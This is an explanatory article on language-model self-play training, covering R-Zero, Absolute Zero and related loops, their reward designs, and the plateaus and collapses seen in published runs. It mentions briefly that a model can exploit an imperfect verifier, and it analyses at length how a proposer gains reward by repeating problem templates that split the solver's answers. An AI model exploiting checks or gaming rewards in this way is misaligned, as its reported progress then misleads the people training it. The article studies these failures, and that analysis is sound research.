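# Plateaus and collapse in language-model self-play

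## How a language model trains on problems it sets itself

Self-play trains an AI system on experience that the system generates itself. In the classic examples, TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned Go, chess and shogi the same way. Since about 2024, researchers have applied self-play to language models. In the version that has drawn the most interest, a model writes its own problems, mostly in mathematics or programming, answers them, trains on the results and repeats the process.

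Training a model on problems it sets itself is appealing largely because it would save human work. The standard way to improve a model's reasoning needs thousands of problems with reliable answers, which people have to write and check. Test scores rise at first when a model sets its own problems, but Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the gains often level off quickly and sometimes reverse.

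### Rewards, verifiers and GRPO

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same model can give ten different answers to the same question, and self-play loops depend heavily on this variation. The probabilities come from pretraining on a huge body of text. The model before any self-play is called the base model, and researchers measure gains against it.

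In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a rule gives that answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The model does not need worked solutions to imitate, but it does need a rule that gives high rewards to right answers. How well a rule can do this depends heavily on whether a verifier exists.

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct without relying on the model's own judgment. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected one. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check, accepts or rejects a proof. The rules of a game determine who won. Usually the verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on self-play for writing programs, treats verification as the basic difficulty of the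 approach, because a model can exploit an imperfect check. This harms both the model's training and the choice of the next problems, which depends on how well the model did on the last ones.

Many of these loops turn rewards into network updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and two out of five are right, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update raises the probability of the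 tokens in the right answers and lowers it for the wrong ones. To keep the change small, GRPO clips how much an update can gain from moving a token's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its previous version.

GRPO scores each answer only by comparing it with the other answers in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this is why people tend to run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a model that sets its own problems has to find ones it gets right only some of the time.

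### Three families of loop

Self-play methods differ a good deal in how much the model does for itself. In one family, the model supplies only answers, or judgements of answers, and is never rewarded for writing a better problem. The best-known example is SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). As described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit that implements SPIN, training starts from a set of prompts with human-written answers. The previous version of the model writes its own answer to each prompt. A preference-learning method, direct preference optimization, then trains the model to prefer the human answer over the model-written one, and the improved model writes the answers to be rejected in the next round. The SPIN paper acknowledges that this process converges only when the model's answers have the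 same distribution as the human ones, so the human data limit how far the model can improve. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from the same year, does not use human answers as the target. Instead, according to *SPADE* (2026), the model judges its own outputs and trains on those judgements as preferences.

Other methods return to the older approach of having copies of a model play a game against each other. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. The model is told at the start of the text which side it is on, and at each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move. It receives a reward only when the game ends, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Since one side of a game can have a built-in advantage,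 such as the first move in tic-tac-toe, Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtract it, so that the model isn't rewarded for that advantage. They hope that habits such as working through cases one at a time will carry over to mathematics and science questions. The rules always score the game correctly and take little compute to apply, but the model can influence what it practises only through the positions that arise in play.

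In this kind of self-play, a proposer writes problems, a solver answers them, and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's results. The two roles can belong to separate models or to one model under two different prompts. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the general scheme. The solver makes several attempts at each task, and a verifier marks each attempt 0 or 1. That mark is the solver's reward, and the average mark is the solve rate. The proposer's reward is some function of the solve rate, commonly 1 minus the solve rate for tasks that the solver sometimes but not always manages. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) adds a data gate, a rule that decides which proposed problems enter the training pool.

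These loops differ mainly in where the right answer comes from. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes it with the Python interpreter. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and a system called Self-Questioning Language Models take a vote among the solver's own answers. In SPICE, another loop that Yu and colleagues compare with these, the proposer builds its question around a document from a large collection, and the answer comes from that document. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended requests that have no single right answer, so a separate model trained to predict human preferences scores each response. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, plus a bonus for sensible exchanges. Without that bonus, the play sometimes degenerated into nonsense.

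### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero is a nearly minimal version of the proposer–solver design. It uses only a base model and a prompt asking for mathematics problems, with no human examples, documents or verifier. Huang and colleagues ran it on several open models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with about four billion parameters.

The loop begins with two copies of the base model, a proposer (called the Challenger in the paper) and a solver. Each round consists of training the proposer, building a set of problems, and then training the solver. Each copy stays frozen when it is not being trained.

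The proposer is prompted to act as an expert setter of competition problems. It must write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, avoid famous contest problems, and put the problem statement inside a pair of tags, followed by a final answer. The published algorithm doesn't use that final answer. A problem without the tags gets a reward of 0. For every other problem, the frozen solver writes ten answers, and the loop treats the most common one, called the pseudo-label, as correct. The answer agreement, p, is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", although nothing outside the model checks whether the pseudo-label is correct.

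The main part of the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

Suppose the proposer asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and five of the solver's ten answers are 33, three are 34 and two are 50. The pseudo-label is 33, which is correct. Agreement is 0.5, so the reward is 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the maximum. If nine of the ten answers had been 33, the reward would have been 1 − 2|0.9 − 0.5| = 0.2. The reward doesn't depend on whether the pseudo-label is correct, so it would also have been 1 if five answers had been 34, and it can be 1 for a badly posed problem that splits the solver's answers the same way.

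Aiming for an even split makes sense under GRPO, because the solver's answers to a problem carry no signal when they all match the label or all miss it. R-Zero's solver writes five answers per problem during its own training. If each answer has a one-half chance of matching the label, all five come out alike about 6% of the time. At a nine-in-ten chance, the figure is 59%. Huang and colleagues offer a more formal argument from earlier theoretical work. The KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where p is the solver's chance of success and β is a constant of the training set-up. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2. The argument is weaker than it may look, because a lower bound on the remaining divergence does not establish that training reduces it fastest there. Also, p in the loop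 is agreement with a vote, so the "ideal" solver is the one that best reproduces the vote.

A second term in the reward discourages repetition. The software compares every pair of problems in a batch by BLEU, a score from machine-translation research that measures how many word sequences two texts share. It then groups problems whose distance, 1 minus BLEU, falls below 0.5. Each problem loses an amount equal to the size of its group divided by the size of the batch, and the total reward cannot fall below 0:

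reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − group size / batch size)

In a batch of 128, a problem worded unlike all the others forms a group of one, and its reward drops by 1/128, less than 0.01. If 32 problems have nearly the same wording, the reward for each drops by 0.25. A problem in that group with five matching answers then gets 0.75 instead of 1, and one with nine matching answers gets 0. The comparison covers only wording within a single batch, so a problem that repeats one from an earlier batch or round is not penalized.

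The proposer trains on these rewards with GRPO for 5 steps. Because its prompt is always the same, GRPO compares each problem with other problems from the same proposer, in groups of four.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver answers each one ten times, 80,000 answers in all, and a vote again supplies the pseudo-labels. Only problems with 3 to 7 matching answers go into the solver's training set. This is R-Zero's data gate, and the band it lets through fits the reward closely:

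| Matching answers out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward before the penalty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Problem kept for the solver | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Huang and colleagues intend this filter to remove problems that are too easy or too hard, along with some bad ones, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or that the vote is unreliable. The lower limit is still quite permissive. Three of the solver's ten answers are enough to set the label, provided that no other answer has more, so a problem can enter the training set even when the other seven answers disagree with its label.

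Last, the solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining problems. It writes five answers to each, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. Nothing checks the reasoning. In the divisibility example, training makes the answer 33 more probable and 34 less probable. Because the vote that fixed the label took place before this training began, the solver is learning to agree more consistently with its own earlier majority, which is an improvement where that majority was right.

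The next round then starts, with the proposer facing a stronger solver. Huang and colleagues count progress in solver steps, so "step 15" in their results is the end of round one and "step 45" is the end of round three, where they report their main scores.

### Absolute Zero, where Python supplies the answer

Three months before R-Zero, Zhao and colleagues published a training loop that needs no vote. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses a single model to both set and solve problems, all of them about short Python programs. Each problem comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Hiding any one of the three gives a task, so there are three types of task.

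One example program from the paper takes a list of the digits 0 to 4, replaces each digit according to a table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays 4), and adds up the results. For the list [4, 1], it returns 7.

- In a deduction task the solver sees the program and [4, 1] and has to predict the output, 7.
- In an abduction task it sees the program and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it. Several lists will do, [3, 0, 2, 4] among them, so the check runs the program on whatever the solver suggests and accepts any input that returns 7.
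- In an induction task the program itself is missing. The solver sees half of a set of input–output pairs along with a short description in words, and it has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for the other half. The hidden pairs stop it from passing with a program that merely lists the cases it has seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it gets an existing program and writes new inputs and a description of the program. The proposer doesn't need to know the answer, because Python runs the program and, if the run succeeds, its output is correct by definition. The system rejects programs that raise an error or use forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers or the time of day, and it runs each program twice to check that the output does not change. Triplets that pass go into a store, regardless of the reward the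 proposer earned for them. The store begins with a single trivial example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model uses it to write the first tasks. For later deduction and abduction proposals, the prompt includes six past examples from the store and an instruction to write something different.

R-Zero accepts a problem when the solver's answers disagree neither too much nor too little, whereas Absolute Zero accepts one when its code runs. Labels in Absolute Zero are therefore correct to the extent that the software checks are sound. However, the loop can practise only on problems that a Python interpreter can check, while R-Zero can pose any mathematics problem with a short final answer. Zhao and colleagues hope that skill at reasoning about programs carries over to other subjects, and they test their models on mathematics benchmarks as well as on code.

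The solver attempts each proposed task eight times, and the share of correct attempts is the solve rate. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Four successes give a reward of 0.5, and one success gives 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but it is highest for tasks the solver gets right only once. R-Zero's reward peaks at an even split. The difference may be partly due to how each system checks answers. Zhao and colleagues use Python to supply the correct answer, so one success in eight shows that the task has a solution the model can reach. R-Zero chooses its label by a vote among the solver's ten answers, so one match in ten means only that all ten answers were different.

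The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in R-Zero. With added penalties, a well-formed wrong answer in practice scores −0.5 and a malformed one −1. Proposals that fail the validity checks also count as malformed, which gives the proposer a reason to write working programs. R-Zero has no real counterpart to this incentive, because a problem without its tags scores 0, the same as a problem to which the solver always gives the same answer.

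Unlike R-Zero, Absolute Zero has no frozen phases, and both roles learn at each of its 500 steps. Each batch holds 64 examples for each of the six combinations of role and task. Instead of GRPO, which measures each reward against those of other answers to the same prompt, Absolute Zero uses a variant of REINFORCE++ that measures each reward against the average for its own combination of role and task. Its 500 steps therefore can't be compared directly with R-Zero's 45 solver steps, and neither can the points at which their curves turn.

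Absolute Zero and R-Zero also ran their loops with a fixed proposer, which wrote problems from its prompt but was not trained. In Absolute Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on code and mathematics benchmarks was 39.8 for the base model, 45.4 when only the solver was trained and 46.8 when both roles were trained. In R-Zero, the corresponding averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were 48.64, 52.10 and 53.72 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 42.57, 45.01 and 49.93 for Qwen3-4B-Base. In two of the three cases, then, most of the improvement came from practice on problems the model could already write when asked, and training the proposer added between one and two points. For Qwen3-4B-Base, about two thirds of the gain came from training the proposer.

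## Plateau, decline and collapse in the published training runs

How much a model gains from self-play depends on when the training stops. R-Zero's main scores for Qwen3-4B-Base were measured after round three. When Huang and colleagues ran the loop for one more round, the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks dropped from 49.12 to 46.52. Other researchers have since continued the same loop to five and ten rounds and found bigger drops. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), several papers on models that learn from their own output report gains that stall or reverse over many rounds, and there is still no unified explanation.

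### What counts as a collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" loosely. Huang and colleagues apply it to that drop of 2.6 points, which left the model well above its starting score. Three terms distinguish the outcomes more clearly, based on the held-out score, which is the average accuracy on benchmarks that the loop never trains on.

- In a plateau, the held-out score stops rising over further rounds.
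- In a decline, it falls from its peak but stays above the base model's score.
- In a collapse, it falls to the base model's level or below, so the training has achieved nothing or done harm.

R-Zero's held-out score is the average over seven sets of mathematics problems written by people, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to two years of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Scores on such tests vary a little even when the model stays the same. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points to that benchmark and almost half a point to the seven-benchmark average. Huang and colleagues reduce the noise by having the model answer each AIME problem 32 times, but their paper still gives three different averages for Qwen3-4B-Base after three rounds: 49.93, 49.07 and 49.12. These differ by almost a point, so a smaller change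 from one round to the next means little, and a score within a point of the base model's is effectively the same.

### R-Zero after round three

The 4B model began at 42.57 and scored 48.06, 48.44, 49.12 and 46.52 after rounds one to four. Round one produced more than four fifths of the gain to the round-three peak. Rounds two and three together added only about one point, so the score had nearly plateaued before it fell. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also describes an early solver plateau. The drop in round four was a decline rather than a collapse, because the model still scored almost four points above its base.

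Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model both writes and solves the problems. It did worse from the start, scoring 47.31 after round one and 46.95, 45.57 and 43.89 after the next three. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies its answers, so overconfidence can't corrupt the labels in the same way.

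Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, extended R-Zero to five rounds as a comparison for their own method. The 4B model scored 49.1 after round three and 42.9 after round five, against a base score of 42.58. It lost almost all of its 6.5-point gain, which is a collapse by the definition above. An 8B model ended at 53.1, down from 54.69 but still about four points above its base score, which is a decline.

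The R-Diverse paper is good evidence for the decline but not for the height of the peak. Five of the seven benchmark scores it lists for three rounds of R-Zero on the 4B model match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, which suggests that Li, He and colleagues reprinted them. The other two, both from AIME, account for the whole gap between 49.93 and 49.07.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the longest run of the unmodified loop in *Questioning the Questions*, which introduces a method called R-Quest. They used the released code to train R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds. The score peaked at 49.10 in round three, as it had in the original, then fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the base model's 46.17. Their set-up differed slightly from the original in that the proposer wrote 10,000 candidate problems per round instead of 8,000, and the filter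 also admitted problems with eight matching answers out of ten.

| Run | Base score | Best reported (round) | Last reported (round) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Huang and colleagues | 42.57 | 49.12 (3) | 46.52 (4) | decline |
| 4B, one model in both roles, Huang and colleagues | 42.57 | 47.31 (1) | 43.89 (4) | decline |
| 4B, Li, He and colleagues | 42.58 | 49.1 (3) | 42.9 (5) | collapse |
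| 8B, Li, He and colleagues | 49.18 | 54.69 (3) | 53.1 (5) | decline |
| 4B, Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.17 | 49.10 (3) | 34.60 (10) | collapse |

Both later papers present a competing method, so their authors had some reason to show R-Zero at its worst. But Huang and colleagues had already reported the fall in their own system, and their first author, Chengsong Huang, is also an author of *Questioning the Questions*. The falls of 2.6, 6.2 and 14.5 points in the 4B runs are also much larger than the noise. How far the timing generalizes remains uncertain, because every peak at round three in the table belongs to a Qwen3 model.

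### Model collapse and falling entropy

"Model collapse" refers to a different phenomenon, best known from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. When a new model trains on text that an older model generated, rare kinds of text vanish first. If one in a thousand of the older model's documents contains an unusual phrase, a sample of 500 documents has about a 61% chance of not including it, and a new model trained only on that sample will hardly ever produce it. Later generations then have no examples from which to relearn the phrase, so each model's output becomes narrower than the last.

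Model collapse is a loss of range in a model's output, while a collapse in self-play is a fall in its test score. A model can lose rare material and still pass the same tests, and its score can fall because it learned wrong answers, however varied its writing is. The training is also different. In the standard account of model collapse, the new model imitates everything in the sample, whereas R-Zero's solver raises the probability only of answers that match the majority vote, on problems that change every round.

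Huang and colleagues suggest model collapse as a possible cause of R-Zero's decline, because the accuracy of the pseudo-labels alone did not predict when each model began to get worse. They did not test this hypothesis.

Policy entropy also often falls during self-play. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, it is about 0.69 (in natural-logarithm units) if they are equally likely and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training of a 3B and a 7B model, at different speeds. In the ordinary version, entropy stayed higher when the model was writing problems than when it was solving them. Entropy fell more slowly in a 3B version with a frozen proposer, probably because both roles update the same weights in the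 ordinary version.

The paper calls this "entropy collapse", but scores can still rise while it happens. In the original Absolute Zero experiments, Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7 and 10.2 points for coder models of the same two sizes. Earlier work on reinforcement learning with verifiers had found the same trade-off, with models exploring less and becoming more accurate. If most of a model's answers to a problem are right, making those answers more likely improves its accuracy.

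Low entropy can cause trouble later, however. Under GRPO, a solver that always gives the same answer to a problem learns nothing more from it, even if the answer is wrong. This could well cause a plateau, but it doesn't explain why a score would then drop by ten points. Li, He and colleagues measured the entropy of R-Zero's proposer over 200 samples and found that it stayed low throughout the rounds when the solver got worse, but this doesn't establish which led to the other.

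### Two scores for the same base model

Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base scores 42.57 before training and 49.93 after three rounds of R-Zero, a gain of 7.36 points. On the same seven benchmarks, Li, Huang and colleagues report 46.17 and 49.10, a gain of 2.93. Most of the gap between the two gains comes from the untrained model's scores, which differ by 3.60 points, while the scores after training differ by only 0.83.

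| Benchmark | Base, Huang and colleagues | After R-Zero, same paper | Base, Li, Huang and colleagues | After R-Zero, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.70 | 57.27 | 47.34 | 54.84 |
| Minerva | 38.24 | 52.94 | 51.84 | 54.78 |
| MATH | 68.20 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 76.20 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 92.12 | 88.63 | 92.42 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.04 | 44.59 | 39.11 | 42.37 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.30 | 9.60 | 11.35 | 12.29 |
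| AIME 2024 | 6.70 | 13.40 | 10.73 | 10.83 |
| Average | 42.57 | 49.93 | 46.17 | 49.10 |

Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, accounts for over half of the gap between the two base scores, and MATH for about a quarter. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero adds 14.70 points on Minerva, while Li, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 2.94.

One known difference is that Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers, while Li, Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B. Both groups used a language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference because answers to these benchmarks can take several equivalent forms. A stricter judge would presumably lower the trained model's scores too, but the two groups' scores for that model agree to within two points on Minerva.

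A better explanation would have to involve something that affects the base model most. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may not put its final answer where the software looks for it, or may keep writing after it has answered. Small differences in how the software extracts answers could then lower its score by many points, while a few steps of reinforcement learning would teach it the expected format. If so, part of R-Zero's large gain in round one came from the model learning to present answers it could already find. Neither paper tests this conjecture.

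Whether a result counts as a decline or a collapse can also depend on the base score. R-Zero's score of 46.52 in round four is a decline if the base score is 42.57 but a collapse if it is 46.17. Strictly, a score should be compared only with a base score from the same evaluation, which makes this result a decline. The round-ten score of 34.60 is far below both base scores, so either one supports the finding that the unmodified loop can leave a model worse than it started.

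Some of the discrepancies enlarge R-Zero's gains. For OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Meta's Llama, Huang and colleagues report a base score of 26.64 and a gain of 2.68 points, while Li, Huang and colleagues report 24.90 and a gain of 3.35. The reported scores also differ outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 academic fields, Qwen3-4B-Base scores 50.58 in the R-Zero paper, 51.41 in *Questioning the Questions* and only 37.38 in the R-Diverse paper. With a base score that low, almost any trained model will appear much improved.

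### What the best checkpoint hides

For each method and subject area, the main tables in *Questioning the Questions* report the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the highest average over five rounds. They therefore list R-Zero at 49.10 in mathematics, and its later fall to 34.60 appears only in the separate ten-round experiment. Because the checkpoint is chosen separately for mathematics, code and general reasoning, the three scores in a row may come from different rounds, and so from different versions of the model.

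The highest of several checkpoint scores also tends to overstate true performance slightly. If five checkpoints were equally good and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would average almost 0.6 points above their true level. That is small compared with R-Zero's fall but about the same size as the differences between some competing methods.

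In these experiments, the only way to find the best round, and so to know when to stop, was to test each checkpoint on problems with human-written answers. Even a loop described as needing no human data therefore relied on outside information, although the model never trained on those problems. Stopping every run after the same number of rounds does not solve this. Huang and colleagues report their main results after three rounds for every model, which is the peak for the 4B model but two rounds too late for a 0.6B model that they trained in the same way. For anyone who wants to run such a loop where no benchmark exists, the score from the last round of a run whose length was fixed in advance is more useful than the best score.

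### Larger models fall later

Huang and colleagues trained 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models and conclude that larger size delays the fall in scores but does not prevent it. The 0.6B model peaked after one round and the 4B model after three. The 8B model in the R-Diverse paper fits this pattern. By round five it had lost 1.6 points of a 5.5-point gain, while the 4B model had lost nearly all of its gain. But that experiment ended at round five, and the ten-round run used only the 4B model, so it is unknown whether the 8B model would eventually have fallen to its base score too.

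In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues found that a 3B model levelled off during training, while 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. These curves measure only the skills that the loop practises, which are predicting a program's inputs and outputs. For code and mathematics benchmarks that test other skills, the paper compares scores before and after training. The 3B model gained 5.7 points, the 7B model 10.2 and the 14B model 13.2.

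Size may not be the main reason that these models kept improving. Absolute Zero's 3B model levelled off, while R-Zero's similarly sized 4B model eventually fell below its starting score. An obvious difference is that Python supplies the answers in Absolute Zero, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Larger models do not always gain more. In Absolute Zero, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 3B Qwen model, which was far better at code before training. In R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 7.36 points and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.08.

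The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and the largest one trained on its own majority votes has 8 billion. A delay of two rounds between models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters is very weak evidence of what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions.

### Earlier loops with fixed problems

Before researchers trained models to write problems, they ran loops in which only the answers changed from round to round. These loops also stopped improving, but their scores did not fall nearly as far.

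SPIN trains a model to prefer human answers over its own. Using 50,000 examples from a dataset on which a 7B model had already trained, it raised the model's average score on a public leaderboard of general benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* reports that the score rose over successive rounds, while further ordinary training on the same dataset stopped helping or made the model worse. SPIN's gains must eventually level off because the human answers set a limit. Self-Rewarding Language Models have no such fixed limit, but they depend on how well the model can judge its own answers.

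Both methods began with general instructions. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang and colleagues, applied repeated preference training to reasoning problems, where a final answer can be checked against a known one. *Progress or Regress?*, by Wu, Li and Liu (2024), then examined how long such gains last. It used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four datasets, covering common-sense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. All the problems came with correct answers, and the models first trained on those answers.

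In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. Wu and colleagues marked them against the known answers and trained the model on its correct answers only, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or by alternating between the two methods. Test accuracy generally rose for several rounds, then levelled off or dropped slightly after four or five. The best case was Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, which went from 41.6% to 53.91% in five rounds of training on its correct answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same model improved only from 5.88% to 8.1%.

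The best training method depended on how often the model was already right. Models that did well on a task after the first round tended to gain more from training that included pairs of right and wrong answers, while weaker models gained little from such pairs alone.

As accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied, and the models did worse on problems unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal". A rising score on familiar kinds of problem can therefore hide a loss elsewhere, which is a reason to test self-play models on more than mathematics.

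These experiments suggest that a plateau can occur without bad problems or wrong labels, because Wu and colleagues used human-written problems with correct answers throughout and still saw one. The deep falls in R-Zero are harder to explain in the same way. Unlike the older loops, R-Zero uses problems that the model writes and answers that it votes on, and either could have caused the falls. The comparison is rough because the older loops used different models and training methods, and Wu and colleagues describe results after four or five rounds, not ten.

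*Survive or Collapse* tests loops in which a proposer writes a program and a solver predicts its output. It compares seven combinations of proposer reward, solver reward and data gate. One version of the task uses Python. To rule out quirks of Python as the cause, the other uses a tiny artificial language with 15 operators and a fully predictable interpreter. Without the gate, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this work, that loops collapse by default when they lack either a sound gate or a reward tied to something outside the model.

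## Problems that are worded differently but test the same skill

In the older loops, people had written the problems and only the answers changed, so the range of exercises stayed the same from round to round. R-Zero lacks this protection because its proposer writes the solver's problems and tends to end up writing variations on a few exercises.

### Wording and task type

A task type is a group of problems that share an underlying structure and ask for the same thing, even if their wording or numbers differ. Li, He and colleagues give several examples generated in their experiments. One asks for the smallest positive whole number n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5. Another uses the divisors 5, 7 and 11, and a third uses 3, 5 and 7. The answers are 3, 20 and 54, but the same method finds all of them.

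Changing a problem's story can hide repetition better than changing its numbers. In one problem, a town paints a row of 10 houses in three colours so that no neighbours match. In another, a mayor chooses from 10 colours for a row of 20 houses under the same rule. With k colours and n houses, the answer to both is k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹. The problems share few phrases, so a score based on shared phrases counts them as different.

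A set of problems can therefore be varied in three ways, and each can change without the others:

- in wording, if the problems share few phrases;
- in task type within a round, if the solver practises many different exercises before the next round starts;
- in task type across rounds, if the new exercises differ from those of earlier rounds.

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems within a single batch. Li, He and colleagues use the term "diversity illusion" for training problems that look varied but concentrate on a few recurring patterns. They call the illusion "surface" when differently worded problems pose the same task, and "local" when each batch looks varied but repeats material from earlier rounds.

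Li, He and colleagues give an example of the surface kind that fits the local kind better. Three problems ask how many ways the letters of MATHEMATICS can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent, and they differ only in opening phrases such as "Find the number of ways" and "How many ways can you". Li, He and colleagues suggest that a BLEU filter might let all three through. By a rough word count, each pair scores above 0.5 on BLEU, so R-Zero would group them if they appeared in the same batch. But they came from different rounds, so R-Zero would never have compared them.

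### Why a reward for difficulty favours a few types

R-Zero's main reward depends on how evenly a problem splits the solver's answers, and it scores each problem separately, regardless of what else the proposer has written. If one task type reliably produces an even split, the proposer can get the maximum reward by writing only that type, and reinforcement learning pushes it to do so. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* adds that nothing outside the two models establishes whether a problem is hard. A template that reliably makes the solver give wrong or inconsistent answers gets as much reward as a problem that needs new reasoning.

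The proposer is also biased before training starts. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a model sampling its own high-probability outputs, without outside correction, generates mostly tidy, familiar tasks and too few of the rarer, more demanding ones. The argument is about open-ended tasks that software can't check, but it seems to apply to R-Zero too, since R-Zero's proposer receives the same prompt every time.

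The repetition penalty is supposed to counteract this. Suppose a proposer can write only two task types. Type A splits the solver's answers evenly and earns 1, while type B earns 0.8. If the penalty works perfectly, each problem loses an amount equal to its type's share of the batch. Training then shifts probability from B to A as long as A earns more. When A fills 60% of the batch, its problems lose 0.6 and B's lose 0.4, so both types earn 0.4 and the shift stops. Even an ideal penalty of this form allows considerable concentration, but it keeps type B in use.

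Now suppose that the penalty measures wording, and that type A's problems fall into 22 equal wording clusters. Each cluster holds 0.6/22 of the batch, so the penalty drops from 0.6 to about 0.03. Type A now earns about 0.97, while type B can earn at most 0.8. Even if type A filled the whole batch, its problems would lose only 1/22, or about 0.05, and would still earn more than type B. The reward would therefore not stop type A from taking over. R-Zero does not scale up the penalty to compensate. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which uses the same formula in another loop, also gives the penalty a weight of 1.

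Equal clusters are the extreme case. If one cluster held half of type A's problems, each problem in it would lose 0.3, while each of the others would lose about 0.01.

GRPO weakens the penalty further, because a penalty that is the same for all four problems in a group cancels out. If one type makes up 60% of the output, about 13% of groups contain only that type; at 90%, about 66% do. Even a perfect penalty therefore corrects the proposer less as its output concentrates on one type.

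Across rounds, only the difficulty reward pushes the proposer toward new types of problem, because it falls once the solver gives consistent answers to a type. The proposer can often make the solver's answers disagree again by changing the numbers or adding a condition, while keeping the same type of problem.

### How much R-Zero repeats itself

When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated wording, R-Zero's score on the seven mathematics benchmarks with the 4B model fell from 49.07 to 45.76. The base model scored about 42.6, so removing the penalty eliminated about half the gain from self-play. The penalty is evidently useful, even though it leaves a lot of repetition in place.

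Later papers, including *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), have measured the remaining repetition by task type or topic. All of them used a language model of some kind to sort the problems.

| Analysis of R-Zero | What it measured | What sorted the problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | Share of new problems that duplicate one from an earlier round | GPT-4o | 71%, rising to 84% |
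| Li, Huang and colleagues | Share of the solver's training problems in the five largest task types | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% in round one, 69.0% in round five |
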